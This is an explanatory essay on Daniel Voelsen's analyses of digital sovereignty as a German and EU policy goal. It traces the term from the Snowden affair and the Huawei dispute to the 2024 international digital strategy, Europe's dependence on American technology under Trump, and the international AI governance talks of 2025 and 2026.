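# Daniel Voelsen on digital sovereignty as a German and EU policy goal

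## Voelsen, the SWP and the meanings of digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, an economy or a society to decide for itself how it makes and uses digital technology. German politicians adopted the phrase in 2013 and EU institutions some years later, and both now count it among the aims of their digital policy. Its exact meaning is still disputed. The related concept of technological sovereignty extends the idea to technology in general, usually with more emphasis on research and industry.

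Daniel Voelsen heads the Global Issues research division at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a Berlin institute that advises on German foreign and security policy. Before joining SWP in 2017, he spent seven years at the Freie Universität Berlin, in a research centre on governance in places where the state is weak, and wrote a book on when rule by foreigners can be just. SWP's *Dr. Daniel Voelsen* lists his fields as cyber-security, digital policy, internet governance and technology policy, but includes no publication with digital sovereignty in its title. His views on the subject are scattered across submissions to parliament and papers on related subjects, such as satellite internet or Europe's dependence on American technology.

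The SWP employs about two hundred people and advises the German government and parliament, as well as decision-makers in the EU, NATO and the United Nations. It says that personal consultations generally stay confidential. Most of its money comes from a grant that the Bundestag, the German parliament, approves each year within the budget of the Federal Chancellery. The grant, €18.6 million in 2024, pays for all of the institute's core work. Outside funders added €5.4 million that year for particular projects. The SWP accepts no commissioned research and sets its own agenda, though it consults parliamentary and ministry staff on a three-year research plan. The foundation's own capital is €53,000, according to the SWP's *Legal Status*, so the institute could not exist without the grant. Voelsen therefore judges the policy of a government that pays for his workplace, under rules meant to keep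 the funding from influencing his work.

### How the term reached Berlin and Brussels

In the 1990s German governments privatised the telephone network and looked forward to a "global information society" in which borders and the state would matter less. A Bundestag commission warned in 1998 that states could not effectively exercise their authority over borderless communication, but it recommended international cooperation and a leaner state. Talk of sovereignty came from other countries. Finn Dammann and Georg Glasze traced it in *Was heißt digitale Souveränität?* ("What does digital sovereignty mean?"), a 2022 volume by Glasze, Odzuck and Staples. China's leaders used the slogan from about 2005 to justify censorship at home and to demand internationally that states make the rules of the internet. Russia's government followed in the 2010s.

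In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former CIA employee, disclosed that American and British intelligence services were monitoring digital communication on an enormous scale. Hans-Peter Uhl, a conservative member of the Bundestag, called the United States a "digital occupying power". The interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, told parliament that Europe could preserve its digital sovereignty only by gaining technological sovereignty over its networks. Deutsche Telekom promoted a scheme, jokingly called "Schlandnet", to keep traffic between German users within Germany. Critics pointed out that American services could probably still reach the data through American network operators at the Frankfurt exchange point. The demands for closed-off data flows never became policy, but people kept using the term "digital sovereignty", and within a few years they applied it to companies, towns and individual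 users as well as the state.

A dispute over mobile networks then gave the term further momentum. Washington pressed its allies to keep the Chinese manufacturer Huawei out of their new 5G networks. *5G and the US–China Tech Rivalry*, an SWP paper by Voelsen, Tim Rühlig and John Seaman, explains that American officials feared espionage and that intelligence agencies warned the Chinese state could use Huawei to deliberately disrupt Western communications. A few months earlier, in *5G, Huawei und die Sicherheit unserer Kommunikationsnetze*, Voelsen (2019) had separated the narrowly technical side of the dispute from the economic and geopolitical interests at stake.

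Europe depended on both parties. China was central to the supply of hardware, while the United States dominated software and guaranteed Europe's security, the three wrote in the same SWP paper (2019). Both countries threatened or pressured Europe. In March 2019 the German authorities responded with draft rules that admitted only "trustworthy" suppliers and left open whether Huawei was one. By November the government was planning not to exclude any supplier. *Berlin's Preliminary 5G Decision* (2019), from DGAP, another German foreign-policy institute, recommends instead shutting out Huawei and other Chinese companies on grounds of national security and technological sovereignty. The sovereignty argument, first directed at American spying after Snowden's disclosures six years earlier, was now being used to support an American demand.

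In July 2020, at the start of its six-month presidency of the EU Council, the German government announced that it wanted digital sovereignty to be the guiding theme of European digital policy. On 1 March 2021 the heads of government of Germany, Denmark, Estonia and Finland (Angela Merkel, Mette Frederiksen, Kaja Kallas and Sanna Marin) followed up with a letter to Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. They asked the Commission to identify Europe's "high-risk dependencies", devise a policy for them, and set up permanent monitoring.

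Their first preference was for Europe to keep markets and supply chains open. If it could not, it should make the dependence mutual, so that no monopoly or single country had all the leverage. It should build up European capacities only "as a last resort". The four also rejected protectionism and the exclusion of others. The letter refers to the United States only as one half of "a strong transatlantic relationship", which gives some idea of how much the debate has changed since.

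### Sovereign over what, and who?

The Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital Sovereignty* (2026) calls "digital sovereignty" a political high-value word, one that everyone supports and that makes almost any measure sound better. Voelsen has also warned about the term. The Weizenbaum researchers suggest making it more definite by asking who is supposed to become sovereign and over which layer of the technology, whether the devices, the code or the data.

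The Chinese and Russian governments treat the state as the sovereign and its territory as the limit of that sovereignty. Glasze and colleagues list what governments have since justified in the name of digital sovereignty: national firewalls, internet shutdowns, interference with the routing of data, and laws that keep data inside the country. The German routing scheme of 2013 was a milder form of this, with control over networks and data but no censorship.

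Others have industrial capacity in mind. In EuroStack's *European Industry Calls for Strong Commitment to Sovereign Digital Infrastructure* (2025), an open letter of 14 March, the signatories told von der Leyen that Europe must become "more technologically independent across all layers of its critical digital infrastructure". They counted applications, platforms, AI models, chips, computing and storage among these layers. European suppliers would gain from such a policy, which is a reason to check the claim but does not refute it.

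The third reading starts from the individual. In Germany it predates the Snowden affair, as a federal ministry issued a charter on consumer sovereignty in the digital world in 2007. Ten years later the government's advisory council on consumer affairs defined digital sovereignty as consumers' capacity to act and freedom to decide in their various digital roles. Pohle (2020), in *Digitale Souveränität*, found this strand much stronger in Germany than in Brussels, where the Commission treated competent citizens as a welcome side effect of a competitive economy. She also found that the aims for state, economy and individual often conflict. In the 2013 debate, for example, Telekom's critics wanted full encryption of everyone's messages, which protects citizens from their own state as well as from foreign intelligence services.

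Official definitions have dealt with the disagreement mainly by being broad enough to accommodate everyone. In 2020 the German federal authorities spoke of the ability of "individuals and institutions" to play their roles in the digital world independently and securely. In November 2025 all 27 EU states agreed on a longer version that covers individuals, companies and institutions. It importantly adds that they should be able to decide without relying excessively on external actors, but does not specify how much reliance is excessive.

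### Two German answers of 2026

Two papers published within weeks of each other show that interpretations of digital sovereignty still differ widely. In July 2026 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, published *Impetus to strengthen digital sovereignty in Germany and Europe* by Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus. They take digital sovereignty to mean, among other things, that a country's government, businesses and citizens can develop the most important digital technologies and infrastructure themselves, as well as use them. Europe does badly by this standard, having bought 80 per cent of its IT infrastructure and technologies from non-European providers in 2025. The paper therefore proposes industrial remedies, including an "AI Airbus", a jointly founded European company to build a large language model.

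In June the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Green party, had published *Angriffsflächen vorbeugen* ("Preventing points of attack") by Locher and Bacherle. They argue that the aim should be freedom of decision rather than autarky, or complete self-sufficiency. A state must be able to run its digital systems reliably, and to switch or replace them, even in a geopolitical crisis. They cite Ukraine as a warning because its defence relies on the American satellite network Starlink. According to press reports they cite, during talks on a minerals deal in 2025, American negotiators threatened to restrict Starlink.

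The papers do differ, but less than their definitions suggest. Köhler-Geib and colleagues concede that no government will achieve a fully independent chip supply chain in the medium or long term. They also propose an EU-wide purchasing agreement with two or three American cloud providers, and rate its effect on digital sovereignty at 4 out of 5, one point below a similar agreement with European providers. It is hard to see how that rating follows from their definition. Locher and Bacherle want the state to invest in open-source software and steer its orders towards "sovereign" providers. Such support is needed because nobody can switch to a product that does not exist. Under the Bundesbank definition, Europe would be digitally sovereign once it was able to build the technology itself, whereas the Böll definition requires that it be able to switch away from a provider in practice.

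### One office, one American cloud

A district authority that runs its e-mail, calendars and documents on an American company's cloud may or may not count as digitally sovereign, depending on how the term is defined.

If sovereignty means state control, the files have to stay under German or European law, out of reach of foreign authorities. A data centre in Frankfurt, like Telekom's short cables, is only a partial solution, because the company that runs it is still subject to American law. The authority would have to encrypt its files with keys that the company does not hold, or move the service to an operator subject only to European law.

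Under the industrial reading, encryption changes little because the money and know-how still go to America, so the authority should buy from European providers. To help it do so, Köhler-Geib and colleagues propose a framework agreement with three to five European cloud providers, from which every public body, down to the municipalities, could order. They would also change procurement law to make such purchases legally safe, and tighten the rules for critical infrastructure so that the state could require sovereign providers in some cases.

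A resident who applies to the office for housing benefit has other concerns. She needs to know who can see her application, to be able to object if someone uses it for anything else, and to deal with the office without first becoming a customer of the cloud company. The provider's nationality is secondary, because an American company that could not read the files might meet these needs, while a Bavarian one that profiled applicants would not.

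Freedom of decision in the Böll sense would let the authority stay with its current provider as long as it could leave. For that it would need open file formats and interfaces, copies of its data elsewhere, and a second system ready for use. Part of this was German policy before 2026. Pohle describes federal plans from 2020 to make public offices less dependent on single software makers through open standards and easier switching. Moving from one American cloud to another would resolve a dispute over prices, but it wouldn't help if the US government ordered both companies to stop their services. The Weizenbaum Institute cites a precedent from 2019, when the US Department of Commerce forced Google to break off business with Huawei. By 2026 Voelsen was asking how Germany and the EU should prepare for a similar measure.

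### Who makes the rules of the internet

An authority can buy its office software elsewhere, but parts of the internet only work if everyone shares them. For those parts, sovereignty is about who decides. Under multilateral governance, governments decide among themselves, as in the United Nations. Under multistakeholder governance, they decide together with companies, technical experts and civil society. The two models now apply to different areas. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, states increasingly regulate content and applications, while non-governmental bodies still manage standards, protocols and technical infrastructure through multistakeholder procedures.

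The best-known of these bodies is ICANN, a non-profit organisation based in California that manages the internet's global system of names and addresses. The system lets people use names such as bundestag.de instead of the numbers that computers use to find each other. ICANN keeps the central list of endings (.de, .org and so on), records who runs each one, and distributes blocks of numerical addresses to regional registries. It does not carry traffic or take down web pages. It is important because it maintains a single list. If rival lists came into use, the same name could lead to different places in different countries. Governments advise ICANN through a committee but do not run it. Until 2016, the United States supervised its central functions under a contract.

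China and Russia have long objected to this arrangement as American-dominated. Glasze and colleagues recount that they brought "digital sovereignty" into the UN's information-society summits of 2003 and 2005, and later into the General Assembly, and used it to argue for multilateral rules. Iran and Saudi Arabia supported them, and democracies such as India and South Africa supported their criticism of American dominance.

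This puts German diplomats in an odd position, because their government's favourite term is also their opponents' slogan. Pohle observed that, up to 2020, Germany used it freely at home but sparingly in global forums, for fear of helping authoritarian states. When Merkel used it at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Berlin in 2019, she immediately distinguished it from protectionism and censorship. She said that standing up for a common, free and open global internet was itself an expression of sovereignty.

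## 2021 to 2023: a warning about the term and a call for strategy

Merkel's distinction did not reassure everyone. In June 2021 the Bundestag's Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on new technologies, technical standards and geopolitics. In his written submission, *Schriftliche Einreichung im Vorfeld der Anhörung des Auswärtigen Ausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages*, Voelsen (2021) warned the members against putting too much weight on digital sovereignty. The warning takes up one sentence in nine pages, and most of the rest discusses which of Germany's many dependencies on foreign technology call for a response from its foreign policy.

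### When dependence becomes political

His first criterion is whether a technological dependence could turn into a political one with serious consequences. He does not define political dependence, but he cites the American political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who use the term "weaponised interdependence" for states using their control of central points in economic networks to coerce others. So the danger is that another government could use the technology to force concessions.

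Voelsen proposed looking first at the technology that public institutions need to function and that matters most for protecting the population. He also singled out technology whose use could harm fundamental rights. His examples were health care and medical research (which the pandemic had just tested), reliable communication around elections, and the networked equipment of "smart cities". American products led in many of these areas and Chinese ones in some. He wanted the government to examine whether these products could comply with German aims and laws, or whether Germany had to reduce its dependence on them in at least some areas. In that case it could turn to suppliers in Germany, Europe or elsewhere.

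He advised officials to start from what society needs. The four heads of government who wrote to the Commission that March had listed technologies, including AI, quantum computing and the cloud. Germany clearly depends on foreign AI, but so broad a category is little help to a ministry deciding what to do about it. Voelsen suggested looking at the use of AI in health care instead. A hospital that uses an American program to read X-rays, for instance, can find out what would happen to patients if the supplier switched it off and whether another program could replace it.

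Officials would have to repeat the exercise constantly. Many products combine complex components from several suppliers, run on layers of software and are always online, and civilian and military technology are becoming harder to tell apart. Voelsen concluded that state inspectors find it increasingly hard, and sometimes impossible, to check whether a product meets legal and security requirements.

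The criterion helps more with estimating harm than risk. A hospital's engineers can work out how badly a failure would harm the hospital, but whether Washington or Beijing would ever cause one is a judgement about foreign governments. Voelsen left that judgement to politicians, calling it a "genuinely political question" which dependencies are a problem, and on whom.

### The chessboard and the web

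For his response, Voelsen borrowed from another American political scientist, Anne-Marie Slaughter. Her book *The Chessboard and the Web* (2017) recommends viewing international politics as a chessboard on which sovereign states compete and, at the same time, as a web of networks through which people and organisations work together outside the world of states. Voelsen proposed a "double strategy" that would use both.

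Voelsen argued that, on the chessboard, Germany should defend politically sensitive areas with conventional tools. He thought public funding for research, development and education was the most promising of these in the long run, although money cannot force innovation. He liked the example of SPRIN-D, a federal agency that funds breakthrough ideas with little bureaucracy and a fairly high tolerance for risk, much as DARPA does for the American military. The state could also screen foreign investments and restrict exports to keep know-how in the country, and it should consistently enforce its laws on data protection, data security and competition. He wanted the government to help German companies, researchers and civil society groups take part in setting international technical standards without politicising that work further.

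Voelsen hoped the web would break the pattern of rivalry. One way to do this is to promote open standards, technical specifications that any company may use. As more products follow them, customers can change supplier more easily and politicians find it harder to split the world into American and Chinese technical spheres. He acknowledged that German companies could face more competition in markets where they now do well.

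Voelsen also doubted that technology companies still act as agents of their home states, and suggested offering them incentives to follow German and European aims. The incentives are probably the weakest part of the plan, because they cannot release a company from its own country's law, as Google's forced break with Huawei had shown.

He thought new alliances were more promising. Many governments face the same questions about technology and can work on them together without being neighbours. After Joe Biden's election, many Germans expected a great deal from a revival of the transatlantic relationship, but he thought partnerships outside it were at least as worthwhile. He saw Germany's partners in development aid as a good place to start. For joint research, he recommended areas of high social value where commercial competition was not yet fierce, such as "explainable AI" (systems whose results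 people can trace and understand), open-source software for public offices, and reliable ways of making personal data anonymous. In other areas, national competition tended to prevail over cooperation. European states were cooperating on space and cloud computing, but French and German plans for joint work on AI had failed.

The two halves can conflict. Export limits and investment screening are part of the rivalry between states, and a government that blocks a Chinese purchase one year may find Chinese researchers less willing to cooperate the next. Voelsen would limit this rivalry to sensitive areas. He does not say who should decide when a technology is both sensitive and a good candidate for cooperation, as AI in health care could easily be.

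### The word or the policy

In the web half, Voelsen warned that emphasizing digital sovereignty too strongly or one-sidedly could serve the geopolitical narratives of authoritarian states in particular. He had just called talk of a "technology war" needlessly dramatic, so he was discussing language at that point. He gave no example of a Chinese or Russian diplomat quoting a European one. A footnote cites a 2019 chapter by Julia Pohle and Thorsten Thiel on the tension between digital networks and sovereignty.

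Thiel, of the Weizenbaum Institute, and Pohle returned to the subject in a 2020 article. They described digital sovereignty as a "discursive practice", meaning that people use the term to say what ought to happen and seldom to describe an existing legal arrangement. They also found it odd that Western politicians reacted to Snowden by demanding exclusive national control over communications and data instead of criticising the concentration of power he had exposed. In a 2021 article, they questioned the growing habit of equating sovereignty with democracy and European values, without denying that people have real economic and political reasons to want more self-determination.

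Voelsen's warning therefore had a scholarly basis, but one not entirely independent of his own work, since he and Pohle published two articles together in 2022. It remains somewhat unclear from both the warning and the research behind it whether the risk lies in the term or in the policy.

The word matters most in UN negotiations, where German diplomats were already wary of using it. But avoiding it would not solve the problem Pohle (2023) described in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für den Ausschuss für Digitales des Deutschen Bundestages*, that European governments find it harder and harder to explain why China's attempts to steer the digital world are less proportionate than their own. Her examples are the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, EU laws on online services and on the largest technology companies, which also combine market regulation with normative and geopolitical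 aims. She still sees a clear difference, because Beijing claims far more authoritarian control, especially over the flow of information. Filterwatch, which monitors internet censorship in Iran, similarly found Europe's plans for technological sovereignty "not unfamiliar" to people who study repressive states.

Most of the risk seems to lie in the policies a government adopts rather than in its use of the word "sovereignty". The Sovereign Tech Fund, a German programme that finances widely used open-source software, restricts nobody, so an authoritarian government could borrow only its name. A law that forces companies to store data inside the country restricts a good deal and would give such a government a precedent, even if ministers present it as data protection. Voelsen's sentence is consistent with this view, as he objected to one-sided emphasis and not to every use of the term.

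As a remedy, Pohle suggests treating the layers of the internet differently, so that the shared global infrastructure need not be managed by the same principles as data flows or commercial services. Germany could then regulate an American platform without giving up its support for ICANN.

### The protectionism objection

The economists Bauer and Erixon argue in *Europas Streben nach Technologiesouveränität*, a 2020 study for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, that a defensive reading of technological sovereignty would favour protectionist interest groups within Europe at everyone else's expense. German manufacturers need the best technology available, wherever it comes from, and smaller companies depend especially on cheap and reliable foreign services. In their view, subsidies for politically chosen companies have a poor record, and they cite coal mining, parts of the solar industry and former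 state telephone companies.

Bauer and Erixon also cite the first months of the pandemic, when foreign and European digital services kept businesses and schools running, while a few national and European ones failed. They argue that access to foreign technology made Europeans more sovereign in practice. They would rather the EU complete its single market and agree on common rules with the United States and other OECD countries.

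The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American technology companies, helped to pay for the study. These companies stood to lose from sovereignty policy, unlike EuroStack's signatories, who stood to gain from it. A more serious weakness is that the argument about the pandemic provides little evidence about coercion, the danger that Voelsen had in mind. It shows that foreign services were reliable in a crisis, but no supplier's government wanted to cut Europe off during that crisis.

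Voelsen did not discuss the study, but he rejected autarky. He argued that Germany should not try to avoid every dependence or to lead in every technology, and he wanted "conscious and differentiated management" of political dependencies. This answers little of Bauer and Erixon's criticism, because they grant that few European politicians want to seal the continent off. They object to subsidies and restrictive rules, and a government can adopt many of these without approaching autarky.

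Voelsen had doubts about using foreign policy for economic ends. He saw no obvious reason for the state to do so in industries with no particular bearing on democracy or fundamental rights. By that standard, a maker of office chairs or video games could not claim protection. He also preferred funding with an open outcome to picking results in advance, and accepted that German companies might lose some business because of open standards. But he added that economic dependence above a certain size can become political, without saying what size. This leaves a gap, because any large industry in difficulty would have an interest in claiming that it had reached the threshold.

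### Plenty of commitments, no strategy

In its *Digitalstrategie* of August 2022, the German federal government called technological and digital sovereignty the "leitmotiv" of its digital and innovation policy. The strategy dealt mainly with domestic projects, and the government agreed in it to write a separate strategy for international digital policy, the country's first.

In the SWP paper *Deutschlands erste Strategie zur internationalen Digitalpolitik* (December 2022), Voelsen welcomed the plan for a German strategy on international digital policy. He wrote that Germany had no shortage of commitments to abstract goals such as "digital sovereignty" or "strategic autonomy", but had not systematically translated them into a coherent strategy that did not simply follow the division of responsibilities among ministries.

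To work out what such a strategy should cover, he compared the published strategies of nine countries: Australia, China, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. He sorted their contents under nine headings. All nine strategies covered civilian cybersecurity and digital trade, and all except China's covered human rights and democracy. Only four dealt with technical standards. Sovereignty was not one of his headings, and he expected Germany's technological sovereignty to come up in a separate government strategy for research and innovation. He also wanted to leave most questions of security and industrial policy to other documents.

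The first of the three remaining themes was trade, in combination with data protection and sustainability. German exporters need to send data across borders, but the EU's highest court had twice ruled that data protection in the United States fell short of EU standards, mainly because of the powers of American intelligence services. Voelsen proposed diplomacy to win partners over to the German approach. For countries that would not adopt it, he suggested technical and legal workarounds, such as removing names from data before a transfer or new ways of asking people for consent.

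Another theme was development aid, especially for digital infrastructure. About 2.7 billion people, a third of the world's population, were still offline. Whoever builds a country's networks gains lasting influence there, because the networks are difficult to replace. China had understood this early, and the EU was trying to offer an alternative. Voelsen noted that Germany, like many of its partner countries, depended on foreign technology and faced the resulting geopolitical risks. He wanted Germany and these countries to look for answers together. This fits badly with the idea of sovereignty as a race in which Europe has to catch up with America and China.

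His last theme was defending human rights and democracy against governments that use digital technology to control their populations. He wanted Germany to make this part of its security, trade and development policy, because its opponents also work across these fields. He added that praising the multistakeholder model, as German governments had long done, would no longer be enough. Geopolitical conflict was blocking many international forums, and Germany needed its own view of which tasks belong to governments and which to multistakeholder bodies.

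Voelsen clearly identifies the gap in German policy but does not fill it for digital sovereignty. He criticised politicians for leaving the goal abstract, then organised his own proposal around other subjects. This could be read as a sign that he finds the term of little use, though he does not say so.

### Defending what is left

In October 2023, while a draft of the strategy was circulating, the Bundestag's Committee on Digital Affairs asked experts for advice. Pohle devoted much of her submission to the conflicts that arise from the pursuit of digital sovereignty. Voelsen (2023) did not use the term in his seven-page submission, *Schriftliche Einreichung im Vorfeld der Anhörung des Ausschusses für Digitales*. He began from Max Weber's account of politics as the pursuit and exercise of power, and described international digital policy as a struggle for power over how people develop and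 use digital technology. He argued that Germany should insist that anyone who exercises such power justify it.

He called the starting position about as bad as it could be. The United States and China were forcing Germany to reconsider its priorities, authoritarian governments were using digital technology with growing success, and the UN was increasingly deadlocked. Germany had little influence alone, and even its closest allies were difficult. He expected conflicts with Washington to worsen if a Republican won the 2024 presidential election, as one did.

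The ministry's draft had three broad aims (freedom, prosperity and resilience) and nine principles. Voelsen thought this a reasonable foundation, but also wanted precise positions on current disputes, such as those over export controls and encryption. His own priority was to defend the areas of freedom that still existed in the global digital order. He conceded that this might sound very defensive. But he argued that Germany met considerable resistance to its aims outside its closest circle of allies, and that preventing further authoritarian change came before promoting those aims.

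He therefore advised the government to stay engaged in the UN despite the deadlock. Some states were using UN negotiations to spread authoritarian rules, and Germany could counter this only by taking part. It could resist weaker human rights protections in the planned convention on cybercrime and propose a sensible division of labour between governments and multistakeholder bodies. Cooperating only with liberal allies would deepen the existing divisions. However, a democracy that keeps negotiating may end up lending legitimacy to a bad agreement. Voelsen recognised the need for balance but did not say when Germany should leave the negotiations.

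Voelsen saw open-source software, whose public code anyone may use and adapt, as something Germany could fund without anyone else's consent. He argued that the Sovereign Tech Fund was already conducting international digital policy by paying for software used all over the world. He suggested a similar programme for encryption and other technology that supports democracy, modelled on the American government's Open Technology Fund. Such spending can reduce dependence on a single supplier without shutting anyone out, so neither the warning about authoritarian narratives nor most of Bauer and Erixon's objections apply to it. However, it does not give Germany its own chips or data centres.

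### The strategy of 2024

The cabinet adopted the strategy on 7 February 2024. It mentions "digital sovereignty", the "leitmotiv" of 2022, only twice, in passing and without a definition (Bundesregierung 2024). One passage describes open-source technology as a basis of digital sovereignty, and the other calls a strong telecommunications sector vital to the EU and its digital sovereignty.

The strategy is close to much of what Voelsen had recommended. The government rejected "digital protectionism", especially arbitrary rules on where companies must store data, and backed ICANN and the UN's Internet Governance Forum. It promised to preserve and extend *Freiheitsräume* (areas of freedom), a word Voelsen had used in October. This does not prove he influenced the text, as other experts gave similar advice. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport also announced an extra €1.5 million to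 involve companies, researchers and civil society, doubling the previous sum.

Most of the precise positions he had asked for are missing. The government promised to identify weak points in supply chains and reduce critical dependencies "as quickly as possible", but did not say how it would decide which ones are critical. It did not mention encryption. The nine principles are not ranked, so they are hard to use when two of them conflict, as free data flows and lower dependence on foreign suppliers sometimes will.

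The conservative opposition made similar criticisms in the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Für eine ambitionierte und strategische internationale Digitalpolitik* (2024), a motion signed by the later chancellor Friedrich Merz. The members complained that the government's strategy offered extremely general principles without goals or milestones, and counted twelve other government strategies that overlapped with it. They listed neglected fields, including digital trade and cybersecurity, and linked to Voelsen's 2022 paper as evidence. His comparison had found both fields in all nine countries' strategies. The members also demanded that Germany "substantially" reduce its strong dependence on non-European hardware and software by 2030. This set a deadline, but they did not define digital sovereignty either, or say how to measure the reduction.

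An official definition with criteria came only in June 2026, when the German and French governments published a joint paper. *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026), from Germany's new digital ministry, the BMDS, sets out the definition's six dimensions, which include data protection, the ability to change providers and the resilience of infrastructure. Requirements rise with the risk of each use, which is close to Voelsen's 2021 advice to look at applications. The joint paper is not legally binding and leaves out defence and national security. The two governments reject protectionism, as their predecessors did in 2024, but one of their criteria favours providers whose parent company has its headquarters in the EU. Companies from trusted partner countries qualify only under certain conditions.

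## 2025: dependence on the United States becomes the main danger

In 2021 Voelsen left it to politicians to decide which foreign governments might use Germany's dependence against it. In April 2025, early in Donald Trump's second term, he named the United States in *Technologiepolitik unter Trump II* (Voelsen 2025). In the subtitle, he describes the former partner as a danger to Europe's economy and democracy. He had predicted in 2023 that conflicts with Washington would worsen under a Republican president, but his 2025 judgement was much harsher.

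Voelsen looks for a response first in global rules. If governments cannot agree on them, Europe has to rely on its own rules, and if Europe cannot stay united, Germany has to protect itself.

### Loyalty in exchange for deregulation

Voelsen describes a pact between Trump and the heads of the big American technology companies. The executives refrain from criticising Trump's attempt to make the American system of government authoritarian. In return, he regulates their companies lightly and promotes their interests abroad.

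Elon Musk supported Trump's campaign with his money and his platform X, and was then allowed to reorganise the federal government as he saw fit. Other technology leaders moved closer to Trump after the election. Meta ended its independent fact-checking programme. Company heads attended the inauguration prominently, and admission cost a million dollars, according to press reports. By April none of them had publicly criticised the president, even over immigration, where many of them want more skilled workers and he wants tighter limits. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft still faced antitrust cases, which Voelsen expected Trump to keep using as a threat.

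A company's silence is weak evidence of a bargain, since a company that merely feared an antitrust case would also keep quiet. The difference matters for Europe because a frightened company might welcome a European law that gave it a reason to refuse an order from Washington, while one that was content with its bargain would not.

American policy since then fits the description fairly well. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that Trump signed an order in June 2026 under which AI developers can voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences. Three days later he ordered an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. But the companies do not always agree with the government. Anthropic,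 for example, has proposed a global body for AI, which the administration opposes.

Voelsen did not repeat his 2021 suggestion to offer technology companies incentives to follow European aims. If the American government is acting for the companies, it can outbid almost any incentive Europe could offer them.

### Planning for a world without global rules

In September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted the Global Digital Compact, agreeing to regulate important digital developments together but putting off many of the details. Voelsen expected Trump's government to oppose every such binding commitment, including on AI, and saw no other state strong enough to make it give way. Europe could not build global rules without the United States, let alone against it. He therefore advised European governments to assume there would be no effective global regulation for the foreseeable future,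 and to expect more of their own laws.

His evidence was the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where the American delegation refused to support even a non-binding final declaration. Britain did not support it either, although it had initiated such a declaration at its own summit in 2023. Voelsen saw Britain's decision as a concession to Washington. A single summit three weeks after the US presidential inauguration is thin evidence for a long-term forecast, but the forecast has mostly held.

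Voelsen's forecast was least accurate on the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, whose mandate was up for renewal in 2025. He thought that Washington would not support the forum and might, at worst, help to bring it down. On 17 December the General Assembly made the forum permanent by consensus. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), the American delegate did not call a vote and professed strong support for the multistakeholder model. The delegate also objected to anything that "legitimizes international governance of the Internet", and opposed references to the Global Digital Compact and to the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The forum can only discuss policy, so its survival is weak evidence about the prospects for binding rules.

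On AI, Washington went further than Voelsen had predicted. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global framework for governing AI and offered "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to digital sovereignty. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he described digital sovereignty as the belief that countries should build and control every layer of the supply chain themselves. Voelsen had rejected such autarky in 2021. Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) that by September the White House wanted to dissuade the other G20 members from setting up new AI oversight bodies.

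The UN went ahead with its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues write that the scientific panel presented its first report but deliberately made no policy recommendations, and that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting.

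Germany has continued to call for global rules. On 21 September it was one of twenty countries, including Canada, that called for a global oversight body on AI, according to Hallas's *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (2026). The United States did not join them. The next day Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected international regulation of AI, according to AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

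Voelsen did not discuss what would happen if someone other than Europe built institutions without Washington. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project provisionally based in Shanghai. Beijing is also open to international oversight within the UN, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes. Voelsen's forecast was about what Europe could build, so these developments do not refute it. But Europe may have to plan for rules that China has shaped, as well as for having no rules. That would strengthen the case he made in 2023 for staying in UN negotiations.

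The next test will come from Britain. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control of AI, which he hopes the G20 will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
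- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China to take part. Burnham's office does not say whether the compact would be binding. An American signature would prove Voelsen's forecast wrong only if it were. If the compact were not binding, the signature would still make Paris look less typical than he assumed.

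### What Europe depends on, and what it could lose

Voelsen gives three examples of Europe's dependence. Public administration in large parts of Europe would be in danger if Microsoft stopped supplying security updates. Many European companies need American cloud services for their daily business. X, Meta and Google largely set the terms of public debate, and the Chinese platform TikTok is gaining ground. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* puts the American share of the EU cloud market at two-thirds.

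The examples describe different kinds of power. If updates stop, a ministry's computers keep running but become more vulnerable to attack with each newly discovered flaw. A company that loses its cloud service may have to stop work the same day. A platform's owner can change what millions of people see without withdrawing any service.

Voelsen feared that Trump would demand the repeal of much of the EU's digital law, or at least an exemption for American companies. JD Vance, now vice-president, had asked during the campaign why the United States should protect NATO allies that regulate companies such as X. Trump told the Davos forum in January 2025 that he regarded such regulation as a kind of tariff. Europe's military dependence on the United States thus makes it harder to refuse concessions on technology.

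If the EU stopped enforcing competition law, American companies could entrench their dominance and leave European ones little room to grow. The political damage might come sooner, and Voelsen expected that without regulation people would use the platforms even more to spread right-wing populist and authoritarian ideas. He offered no study of how much EU rules had limited this, so it is hard to say how much Europe would lose without them. He also worried that the US government might press companies to weaken the encryption of users' data.

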